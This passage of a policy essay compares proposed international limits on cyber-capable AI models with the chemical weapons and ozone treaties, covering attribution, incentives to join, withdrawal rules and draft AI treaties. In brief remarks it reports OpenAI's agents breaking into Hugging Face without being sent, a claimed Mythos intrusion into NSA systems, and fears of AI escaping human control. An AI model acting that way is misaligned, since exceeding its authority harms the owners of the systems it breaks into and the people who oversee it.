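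The team looked for "reasonable grounds" to believe that something had happened. This is the usual standard for international fact-finding and is lower than a criminal court would require. The team had no authority to convict anyone or declare that Syria had broken the treaty. The table compares its evidence with what investigators might find after a cyberattack by an AI model.

| What investigators must show | Kafr Zeita | An attack by an AI model |
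|---|---|---|
| What the attacker used | The remains of a cylinder, with corrosion and changes in the paint that they could test for chlorine | Malicious code and records of the intrusion, which may not identify the model |
| Where it came from | Witnesses and other evidence of a flight from Hama airbase | Rented or hijacked computers, often in several countries |
| Who was in charge | The military unit that controlled the helicopter | Account records if the model is closed, and often nothing if the attacker downloaded it |

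It is hard to tell from code which model wrote it, because different models can find the same flaw and write much the same exploit, as Anthropic found when it repeated Amazon's test of Fable 5. Investigators could trace the sarin from Ltamenah to Syria's programme because manufacturing leaves impurities. Copies of a weights file are identical, with no such traces to tell them apart, and they give whoever runs them the same abilities.

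A developer could give each copy of a model it stores or shares a distinct mark by slightly changing some of the numbers in the file. A leaked file would then show which server or partner it came from, unless the thief had altered it enough to remove the mark. The mark wouldn't identify someone who used the model to attack a hospital, because the victim normally never sees the file.

The developer of a closed model has better evidence, because it can record requests and match them with the time and target of an attack. An agreement could require developers to keep these records for a fixed period and give investigators the relevant ones. But an account may belong to a front company or to someone whose password the attacker stole, and a government will not readily accept records from a company in a rival country as proof.

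Linking an attack to a state is harder still. International law generally holds a state responsible for private hackers only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Attackers can also plant false evidence. The malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea partly imitated the work of North Korean hackers, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. AI models can make such imitation easier because they can write code in almost any programmer's style.

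Attribution is sometimes possible because intelligence agencies intercept messages, criminals boast, and investigators follow payments and rented servers. But the best evidence often comes from secret sources that a government won't reveal to others, so each country has to decide whether it trusts the accuser.

The parties can rely less on such proof by matching the response to the evidence. Reasonable grounds for suspicion might be enough to warn other states, demand that a company preserve its records or send in investigators, because an innocent party would lose little from any of these. Suspending a party's rights should require stronger evidence.

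A treaty can make each state answerable for what happens on its territory. Under the Montreal Protocol, other countries could ask China to close factories that were illegally producing CFC-11 without showing that its government had ordered the production. An AI agreement could likewise require a party to stop an attack from computers on its soil, whoever was behind it, once another party had sent it the technical details. A government that repeatedly failed to act would be in breach, even if nobody identified the attackers.

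## Giving states a reason to join

No state has to sign a treaty, and an agreement on cyber-capable AI models would achieve little if the United States or China stayed out. Nearly every state joined the chemical weapons and ozone treaties, including some that had to give up weapons or a profitable industry. Their governments already had reasons to want an agreement, and the negotiators added rewards for joining and penalties for staying out.

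### Why the ozone treaty was a bargain

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half and that the government banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978. European governments refused to do the same. Britain in particular listened to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers, and earned foreign currency from CFC exports.

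DuPont, the American company that made more CFCs than any other, disputed the science at first. In 1986 it began to support international limits, after scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and the industry made progress on substitutes. Sunstein thinks DuPont was probably worried about its reputation and also expected to profit from the substitutes. It wanted as many countries as possible to join, because otherwise a competitor could keep making CFCs in a country outside the agreement.

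President Reagan's officials disagreed about how far to go until government economists compared the costs with the benefits. Sunstein gives the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | All parties carry out the Montreal Protocol | The United States makes the cuts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

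The agency had projected that, without controls, ozone loss would cause more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165. By its figures, the treaty's benefits were about 170 times its costs, and American cuts would have brought the United States benefits worth 65 times their cost even if no other country had made cuts. Sunstein concedes that people can question the numbers and that the agency may have wanted a favourable result. But governments act on what they believe, and no systematic analysis at the time contradicted the agency's conclusion.

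The United States still needed the other countries, because their production was growing. The estimated loss of ozone by 2100 was 50 per cent without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the treaty. American negotiators asked for a 95 per cent cut and the Europeans for a freeze. In September 1987 they settled on halving CFC production and consumption by 1998. Mostafa Tolba, who then led the UN's environment programme, later called this a "start and strengthen" agreement, as Durwood Zaelke and Zerin Osho recall in The New Indian Express. The parties began with limited cuts and tightened them, often through adjustments to the treaty, as they gained confidence in the substitutes.

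No government can expect such one-sided figures for restricting AI models. Restrictions would leave in place flaws that defenders would otherwise have found and fixed, and nobody knows how to put a price on attacks that may never happen. AI companies are also in a different position from DuPont, which could support a ban because it had something else to sell to the same customers.

### How the superpowers gave up chemical weapons

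The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let states keep stocks of it. Several states, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it, so for the next sixty years the ban was largely a promise not to use gas first.

By the 1980s the strongest states had less use for chemical weapons. Trained soldiers with masks and suits can survive a gas attack, the wind may carry the gas back, and contaminated ground slows down the attacker's own troops. The superpowers also had nuclear weapons to deter each other. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider this limited usefulness the decisive difference between chemical and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but states have kept them because nothing else gives a government the same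 political power. The US Congress had already ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its ageing chemical stockpile, so the United States would give up less by joining a treaty than it seemed to.

The two largest owners, the United States and the Soviet Union, held more than nine-tenths of the chemical agents that states later declared. In September 1989 they agreed to exchange data on their stocks and visit each other's sites. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The agreement never entered into force, but it showed the other governments negotiating in Geneva that the superpowers were willing to give up most of their stocks.

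Iraq made the treaty urgent. Its forces had killed thousands of people with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, and in early 1991 American soldiers went to war with Iraq expecting to face the same weapons. That May, Bush dropped the long-standing demands for the right to retaliate with gas and to keep a small reserve until other states had joined. The negotiators finished the text sixteen months later.

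The Chemical Weapons Convention also made it expensive to stay out. It required its parties to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties three years after it entered into force. American chemical companies therefore lobbied the Senate to approve it, and their trade association warned that they could otherwise lose up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate voted in favour in April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect. The threat of trade restrictions helped persuade even the most powerful country in the world to join, though security arguments also mattered.

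The history of the chemical weapons treaty suggests that the United States and China could first agree on something modest between themselves, such as an exchange of data, and then take it to other countries. Worryingly, it also suggests that this approach may depend on both countries having largely stopped wanting the weapon, as the United States and the Soviet Union had with chemical weapons.

### What the ozone treaty offered and threatened

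The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had to win over countries with much less to gain than the United States. They used four devices.

One incentive to join the ozone treaty was its ban on trade with non-parties. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, parties had to stop importing the controlled gases from countries outside it, and from 1993 they could not export the gases to those countries either. The ban later covered listed products containing the gases, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could avoid the ban by showing that it kept to the same limits. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) describes such restrictions as one of the most common ways for treaties to deal with states that stay out. Negotiators later disagreed about whether the ban was mainly meant to attract members or to stop companies from moving their factories abroad, but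 it served both purposes.

The economist Scott Barrett notes in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009) that the ozone treaty limits what a country consumes as well as what it produces. If it had limited only production, a party could have closed its own factories and imported the same gas from a non-party, which would have made staying out very profitable.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the gases per person a year could also postpone the cuts by ten years, and increase their use in the meantime to meet basic domestic needs. India and China found this inadequate, pointing out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. India was planning to produce and use more CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, and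 at first refused to join.

So in 1990 the richer parties agreed to finance a Multilateral Fund, which covers "agreed incremental costs" under the treaty. If a refrigerator factory has to buy new equipment to use a different gas, the fund pays the extra cost of the change but not the factory's ordinary expenses. The donors promised $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. (Sunstein puts the initial sum higher, at $400 million.) China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

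The fund has to keep paying for decades because the parties keep adding obligations. By Barrett's count, donors had paid more than $2.5 billion into it by 2009, and the parties agreed on $965 million for 2024–26. The sum for 2027–29 was on the agenda for their meeting in Kigali in November 2026. Zaelke and Osho, who work for an institute that campaigns for faster cuts, urged governments beforehand to make that sum large enough for developing countries to move ahead of schedule. India has to freeze its use of HFCs in 2028 and start cutting in 2032, and its manufacturers are already choosing the equipment they will use then.

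The ozone treaty's rule on entry into force also gave states a reason to join. The treaty would bind nobody until at least eleven states had ratified it and those states accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. A government could therefore ratify early without fear that its own industry would bear the cost while the large consumers stayed out. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications but didn't specify whose, so it could have taken effect without the United States or Russia, which owned most of the weapons. Russia joined six months after it took effect.

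### The point at which joining pays

The trade ban became more powerful as more states joined the treaty, because each new party shrank the market open to states still outside it.

In a simple example, ten identical countries use CFCs. A country that joins the treaty pays 8 to replace them, and its cuts are worth 3 to every country, including itself. Each country also earns 2 from every country it is allowed to trade with.

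Without a trade ban, a country that joins bears a cost of 8 and gets a benefit of 3 from its own cuts. It loses 5 by joining, however many others have joined, so every country stays out. Yet if all ten joined, each would get benefits of 30 for a cost of 8.

Now suppose that parties may trade only with parties, which leaves non-parties to trade with each other. If *k* of the other nine countries have joined, the tenth country's total is:

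Joining: 3(*k* + 1) − 8 + 2*k* = 5*k* − 5

Staying out: 3*k* + 2(9 − *k*) = *k* + 18

| Other countries that have joined | Total if it joins | Total if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 18 |
| 3 | 10 | 21 |
| 5 | 20 | 23 |
| 6 | 25 | 24 |
| 9 | 40 | 27 |

A country is better off joining once six others have joined, and each further member increases what it would lose by staying out. The last countries therefore don't have to be forced to join. But a treaty with only a few members will lose them, because each would do better to leave.

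The other devices help a treaty get past this point. If the treaty binds nobody until seven countries have ratified it, no country can end up bound by a treaty with only three members. If a fund financed by others repaid a country's cost of 8, joining would be worthwhile with only four others in the treaty instead of six.

Real countries differ in size, and a trade ban also loses the parties customers. A few small parties could not have pressured other countries into joining by threatening one. The ozone treaty included the United States and the European Community from the start, so the market outside it was never very attractive.

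Barrett compares this treaty with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, whose negotiators began with targets and hoped that governments would meet them. He concludes that treaty negotiators should first work out which obligations the parties can enforce, and negotiate only about those.

### Whether states want limits on AI models

Lamberth and Scharre judge the prospects of any arms agreement by its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, including the danger that it makes war more likely. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can keep it and check on each other, and how many of them must take part.

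Controls on cyber-capable models are less desirable to states than controls on chemical weapons were. The superpowers kept most of their nerve gas in storage and hoped never to use it, but intelligence services routinely get useful information by breaking into foreign computers. They also need capable models to find the flaws in their own systems. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues more generally that states are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly increase their power. Most cyberattacks kill nobody, so the public doesn't feel the revulsion that gas has inspired since the First World War. An attack that shut down hospitals across a country might change that.

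Governments have much more reason to want an agreement that keeps dangerous models away from criminals than one that limits what governments themselves may do. No government gains when a ransomware gang gets a model as good as its own. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a warning by two academics that a cyberattack on Chinese manufacturing could disrupt the world economy as badly as the COVID pandemic did. The United States would suffer from such an attack even if it had nothing to do with it. An agreement aimed at criminals would resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states kept their weapons and the others promised not to acquire any, an arrangement that many of the others have resented ever since.

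The number of states involved is the most encouraging factor for the feasibility of an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre point out that agreements are easier when few states have to take part, as in the Cold War, and most of the leading AI models come from two countries. They also warn that AI in general is spreading widely. Each open-weight release makes this more of a concern, because a country that now only downloads models may later be able to improve them.

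States may also break a rule on AI by accident. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint ended. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though OpenAI had not sent them to do so. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might not have believed it was an accident. Negotiators should agree in advance on what a party does in the first hours after such an incident.

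Fear of retaliation is also a weaker reason for states to comply. Lamberth and Scharre think states mostly keep to limits on weapons because they expect an enemy to respond in kind. A state has less to fear if nobody can prove that it did the hacking.

### The missing substitute

The ozone treaty could phase out CFCs because another gas would do the same job, and people who bought a refrigerator in 1987 didn't care which gas kept their food cold. Defenders and attackers want much the same skill from a cyber-capable model, and no developer has shown how to build a substitute that is useful only for defence.

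A filtered service such as Fable 5 is the nearest thing to a substitute, but the model behind the filter still has the dangerous ability. Developers of open-weight models can't offer this kind of substitute.

Better software could reduce the need for such models in the long run. Some programming languages, such as Rust, rule out most of the memory errors that attackers have exploited for decades. If companies rewrote their most exposed programs in these languages, a model that hunts for such errors would be less useful to both attackers and defenders. The rewriting would take many years and a great deal of money, and it would not remove other kinds of mistake. But a fund could pay for it, much as the Multilateral Fund pays for new factory equipment.

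### What an AI agreement could offer

For most states, the case for joining would depend on what they got in return. The countries that lead in AI have several things other states want.

| Inducement | Who could offer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to the best models for defenders | Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with their governments' consent | A party's spies could use the same access |
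| Early warning of flaws, with the patches | Software makers, national cybersecurity agencies, companies whose models find the flaws | A warning before the patch is ready tells the recipient where to attack |
| AI chips | The United States, together with Taiwan and the countries that supply its chip factories | The recipient keeps the chips if it leaves |
| Money and specialists for repairs | Rich governments and AI companies | Donors have to keep paying |

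Early access is probably the best of these inducements. A hospital or power company in a poorer country would get protection that it can't buy today, and the developer could cut off anyone who abused their access. China and the United States would be unlikely to accept each other's companies as suppliers, but each could offer other parties access to its own models. There would then be two competing inducements instead of one, though a country that got good tools from either side would still be better off than one that got none.

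Security patches are a poor reward for joining a treaty, because if people in countries that haven't joined can't get them, their computers will be infected and used to attack everyone else. The parties could still warn each other some days before a patch comes out, so that their critical services are ready to install it. These warnings should give only as much detail as defenders need, because intelligence services would want a list of unpatched flaws.

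Restricting chip sales would be the closest equivalent to the trade ban. A country outside the agreement could not easily replace advanced chips, and the few states that control their supply could refuse to sell to it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that the United States should be prepared to threaten this to get a mutual deal, because China will not agree to one that keeps it permanently in second place. This is a sensible reading of Chinese interests, but it means that the United States would also have to offer something. Export controls already deny China the best chips, so easing them would be the natural reward for accepting limits and inspections. American officials would object that the chips could also train the next dangerous model, so the limits and inspections would have to take effect at the same time as the controls were eased.

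A trade ban on the models themselves would work less well. Anyone can download published weights, whether or not their government has joined. The parties could refuse to use models from outside the agreement, but they would lose models that their businesses use. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. The ozone treaty's parties could give up imported CFCs more easily because they were about to stop using CFCs anyway.

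Drafters should also be careful about copying the ozone treaty's ten-year delay. A poor country that kept using small amounts of CFCs did little damage, but if one country let developers publish any model, even for two years, it could supply the whole world with models that can carry out cyberattacks. A treaty could reasonably give poorer parties extra time to pass laws and train inspectors while applying the rule against publishing a listed model to everyone from the first day.

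An agreement could enter into force once states with a set share of the world's computing power had ratified it, much as the ozone treaty used a share of CFC consumption. If the share were high enough, the agreement would bind nobody until both the United States and China had ratified it. Neither country would then have to fear holding back alone. But either could block the agreement by delaying ratification, and other states might lose interest in the meantime.

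### Is restraint rational?

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in November 2026, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly conclude that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China, each judging by its own interests. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they propose limits that states could verify and independent auditors could check.

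Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, does not by itself settle whether states would cooperate. In the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a single round of this game between the United States and China. In its model, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the predicted outcome is that the two countries sabotage each other.

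In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong instead compare the contest to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter does best to help with the stag if he expects the other to help, and to go after a rabbit if he doubts it. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable outcomes, as in the example of the ten countries, and the hunters need confidence in each other more than the threat of punishment.

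Whether the two governments would both be better off with restraint depends on what they would lose by racing. If racing is likely to cause a disaster that would hurt the winner too, restraint looks better for both. Lawfare has published a related argument that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because it preserves the existing balance of power. A government that has a comfortable lead, or believes it does, will find this less persuasive.

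Even in a stag hunt, each side has to be able to see what the other is doing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, denies that such confidence is possible. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He also said that China had already rejected slowing down. The same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, spoke of a growing need for cooperation on AI.

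The RAND Corporation's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models confidence as something that states can build. In the model, two states are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. In every later round, it can comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. The paper finds that a state can't prove to a rival that it is complying if it doesn't know what its own companies are doing. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but the risk of detection has to deter the rest. That risk deters less as AGI seems to draw near, because there is less time left to punish a cheat.

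This last problem may be less serious for cyber-capable models. There is no obvious point at which one side wins for good, so a state that cheats this year still has to deal with the others next year. RAND also suggests that a state might help its rival pay for supervision, since an agreement is only as feasible as the more reluctant side allows. The United States paid for much of the work of destroying Russia's chemical weapons, so American help for Chinese inspectors may be less far-fetched than it sounds in 2026.

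James Lewis doubts that governments are close to this stage. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, he calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons premature. He thinks the major powers must first see the same danger and agree that they must address it. The Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders that shared fear, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. He expects China to believe it can manage the risks without pausing, and thinks it might join talks to slow the United States down. He says that in past arms talks, China was careful to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

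Lewis also sees no lasting way to define a limit on AI. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement on missile exports, can specify a missile's range and payload, but nobody understands AI well enough to write an equivalent. He would rather add to existing treaties, such as the one banning biological weapons, and thinks the world may never need a separate agreement on AI.

His objection to thresholds also applies to cyber-capable models, and what happened to the compute thresholds supports it. But his alternative needs an existing treaty to add to, and no treaty bans cyber weapons. He also described China as unwilling even to hold serious discussions. That has changed a little since he wrote, with the US–Chinese incident channel and the regular talks announced in September, though neither sets any limits.

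Lewis is more convincing about the present, since neither government has shown any willingness to slow its own developers for the other's sake. Martin and Kelly's conclusion could still prove right if the two governments first made their industries easier to observe. This would be useful anyway, because a government needs to know who has its best models to protect them from theft.

### Leaving the agreement

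Before joining, a government will also want to know how it could leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects this to matter more for AI than in most fields, because a state may quickly change its mind about the risks and benefits. If it has no lawful way to leave, it may refuse to join, or join and cheat. But if leaving is too easy, other states can rely less on its commitment.

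The two older treaties have different rules for leaving. A party can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it must say what those events are. A party to the Montreal Protocol must stay for at least four years after its obligations begin and then give a year's notice, but it need not give a reason. No state has left either treaty. The exit rules alone can hardly explain this, since states have left other treaties with similar ones. Canada, whose emissions were far above its Kyoto Protocol target, gave notice in December 2011 and left that treaty a year later. It lost no trade by leaving, whereas a state that left the Montreal Protocol would have faced the trade ban.

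Requiring states to give a reason for withdrawing does not prevent disputes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires a state to cite extraordinary events when it withdraws, and Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons anyway.

Finke suggests four months' notice for an agreement that limits the computing power used in training. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up, he argues, the members would need to be free to respond before it could finish a large data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study he cites require longer notice.

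Four months' notice may be too short for the remaining members. A government could prepare a forbidden training run during the notice period and start it the day its withdrawal took effect. Under Finke's assumptions, the other members would also have time to prepare, but only if they had kept spare chips and staff for the purpose. States that do this seem to expect the agreement to fail. One compromise would let a party leave after four months but keep inspectors at its largest data centres for longer.

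Finke also considers a fixed term, after which the parties vote on whether to continue. A first term of two or three years would make joining less risky, and it fits with how the ozone treaty started modestly and grew. But developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the term preparing for when they ended.

A treaty can discourage members from leaving by offering rewards that they lose if they withdraw. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes that states pay into a common fund when they join and earn refunds as they cut their emissions, so a state that leaves gives up its remaining refunds. An AI agreement could do something similar with technology. A member that used other countries' models through a service, or rented chips in their data centres, would lose access as soon as it withdrew, but it could keep any model weights and chips that it had been given.

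## Testing the proposals made so far

Researchers have drafted several treaties on AI, and governments have signed a number of declarations. None of the drafts below is limited to models that can carry out cyberattacks. Most are meant mainly to prevent loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down a very capable AI system. A negotiator who wants to stop hacking ability from spreading can borrow from these drafts, but has to check whether each clause would work for that purpose.

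### Four drafts compared

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty that would ban any AI system whose training takes more than a set amount of computation. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general treaty to which states would add detailed protocols later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would let development continue under audit and give a network of national AI safety institutes the power to pause it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the training of stronger models.

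| Draft | What it limits | How parties check | Why states would join | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap (2023) | Systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations | States report where their advanced chips are; an agency comes later | A promise to share the benefits of safe AI | The ban on transfer and possession covers them above the cap |
| Framework convention (2024) | Whatever the protocols say, in four tiers of risk | Monitoring of AI facilities, with details to follow | A share in AI's benefits and a say in decisions | Licence holders must keep their weights secure, which rules out publishing them |
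| Conditional treaty (March 2025) | Development that auditors find too risky | Audits of models, security and management | Development continues unless the auditors object | Auditors could step in before publication |
| Halt led by the US and China (November 2025) | New training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Tracking of chips and monitoring of what they do | Security and access to computing; sanctions for those outside | Existing models stay in use |

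Miotti cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for his proposal. His list of forbidden acts (development, deployment, transfer, possession and use) is close to the Convention's own. But he leaves out the general purpose criterion and instead sets a numerical limit that applies whatever the holder's purpose, as in the Montreal Protocol. A hospital that used a banned AI model to check its own network would break the rule, as would a ransomware gang.

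The inducements are the least developed part of his draft. The article on sharing benefits is one sentence long, and the draft includes no fund or trade rule to support it. Scher and colleagues propose stronger inducements. States that join would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and states that refuse could face sanctions. They expect that a coalition containing both the United States and China could bring in nearly every other state, much as the ozone treaty's trade ban worked because the largest markets had joined the treaty.

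### Preventing one dangerous system, or preventing copies

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. They fear that such a system could permanently take power away from humanity, whatever its owner intended. On this view, a company that built one would already have created the danger, even if it kept the weights secure. They also mention large-scale cyberattacks, but as one of several risks that humanity could probably survive.

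The danger from hacking ability, by contrast, grows with the number of people who can run such a model. The first copy of Mythos Preview did little known harm, and delaying wider access by even a few months helps defenders. A short delay is much less useful to Scher and colleagues, who think the halt might have to last for decades.

The two aims lead to different rules. An agreement against the spread of hacking tools could let Anthropic train ever stronger models, provided that it vetted the users and guarded the weights. That would offer no protection to someone worried about superintelligence. An agreement against superintelligence could ignore a small model such as the hypothetical Lockpick, which poses no threat to human control but would be very useful to a criminal with a list of browser patches.

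Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* emphasizes the first of these points. It reports that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the US National Security Agency, confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. If that is accurate, the breach goes well beyond AISI's tests, which used a simulated network that nobody was defending. Yet the essay treats cyberattacks as a smaller problem than superintelligence, for which it considers export controls and pre-release testing far too weak.

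Two of the drafts try to cover both cyberweapons and loss of control. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would put them in a single protocol on public safety. Scholefield and colleagues include cyberattacks among the malicious uses their treaty should prevent, although an earlier TIME article arguing for the conditional treaty is mainly about AI that humanity could lose control over.

Some clauses address both cyberattacks and loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved both, and rules on securing weights, testing models before release and reporting such incidents would have helped against either danger. A cap on training serves the two purposes much less evenly, because it stops new models from appearing but does little about those that people already have.

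### What a cap of 10²⁴ operations would catch

Miotti chose the same cap as Scher and colleagues, and it is very low. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 21 times as much computation. Scher and colleagues note that two open-weight models from 2025 also exceeded the cap. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as it allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic.

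Other authors disagree widely about where regulation should begin. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. None exceeds the European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk, which is also 10²⁵.

Lockpick, which took 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would exceed a cap of 10²⁴. But Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could train an equally good model under the cap less than five months after Lockpick.

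Each draft also has a lower threshold, which is probably more useful for a cyber agreement. Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for any training run above 10²² operations. At the same rate of progress, the compute needed to train an equivalent of Lockpick would stay above that threshold for almost five years, or about three years at the fastest rate in the estimate's range.

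Policing the lower threshold would be a huge job. On the earlier assumptions about Nvidia's H200 chip, a run at the cap itself needs:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10⁹ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 320 chips for 90 days

A run of 10²² operations needs a hundredth as much computing, so one server with eight chips can finish it in about 36 days. The same server could reach Miotti's lower threshold, 10²¹, in less than four days. He would require anyone who develops or uses a system above that threshold to show that they follow suitable safeguards. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about three hundred times as many operations as the threshold, so the duty would fall on a great many ordinary businesses.

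Scher and colleagues argue that checking is practical because developing a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Leading models do need that many, but a training run just above their proposed cap would not. To catch such runs, they propose finding the world's existing AI chips, moving them into monitored facilities and tracking every new one. Intelligence agencies and police would search for undeclared chips using sales records, power consumption, informers and challenge inspections. The OPCW has never attempted anything on this scale.

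They would also restrict research into algorithms that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This addresses the cause of the problem, since better algorithms make a fixed cap go out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers no precedent, because it leaves chemists free to study how poisons work. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and a clever training method may be short enough to send in a single email.

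Miotti expects that his thresholds will need to be lowered, and would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. He also wants a future agency to adjust them. But his articles on revision set no voting rule, so one reluctant state might be able to hold up a change. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote would work here with little change.

His draft also defines the operations that count towards the cap too narrowly. It counts only 32-bit operations, meaning calculations on numbers stored in 32 bits. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process, so a company could claim that it had trained a very large model with hardly any operations that count. Other parties would reply that this defeats the treaty's purpose, and they would probably be right, but the treaty should settle the question before such a model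 is trained.

### Settling the details later

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) describe a framework convention as a treaty in which states first accept loosely defined obligations and then specify them in protocols. Cass-Beggs and colleagues favour this method for AI because states could deal with urgent dangers quickly and take more time over contentious questions such as sharing wealth. Their examples are the UN conventions on climate change and organised crime.

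The ozone treaty better supports the method. In March 1985 about twenty states signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information but didn't limit any chemicals. Negotiators set the first binding limits in a protocol to that convention, the Montreal Protocol, which they finished thirty months later. It took effect at the start of 1989, almost four years after the first states signed the convention.

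Four years was fast for a treaty but would be too slow for controls on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. The protocol that follows a framework convention can also fall short. States signed the climate convention in 1992 and agreed on the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol and Canada withdrew from it. The Montreal Protocol did better because of its terms, including the trade ban and money for poorer countries, rather than because it followed a framework.

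Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose to shorten the wait by negotiating the protocol on public safety as soon as possible, at first among a core group of states. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems in the lowest would face no common rules. Developers and users of systems in the second would need a licence, which could require outside safety tests and enough security to keep determined hackers from stealing the weights. Only an international laboratory could build systems in the third, and nobody could build those in the fourth until adequate safeguards existed.

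The tiers depend on risk rather than computation, so they could in principle cover a small model trained for hacking. The proposal relies on "the best available science" to determine how risky a given system is. That is the hardest question for cyber-capable models, and the United States and China would each have a preferred answer. If Chinese experts put Mythos Preview in the third tier, Anthropic would have to hand its work over to an international laboratory, which American officials would call a seizure.

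Miotti also postpones difficult matters. Under his proposal, the parties would promise to negotiate in good faith over an international agency and access for independent investigators. Until those talks succeeded, a complete ban would be in force, but the parties would have only each other's reports as evidence of compliance. Suspected violations would go to the UN Security Council, where the two leading AI powers each have a veto.

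The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, spent more than a decade in talks and finished with an annex on inspections that is longer than the treaty's main text. States knew before they signed which plants inspectors could enter and how much notice they had to give. An AI agreement can't wait ten years, but its parties will want to know the same things before they accept a ban.

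### Auditors who could order a pause

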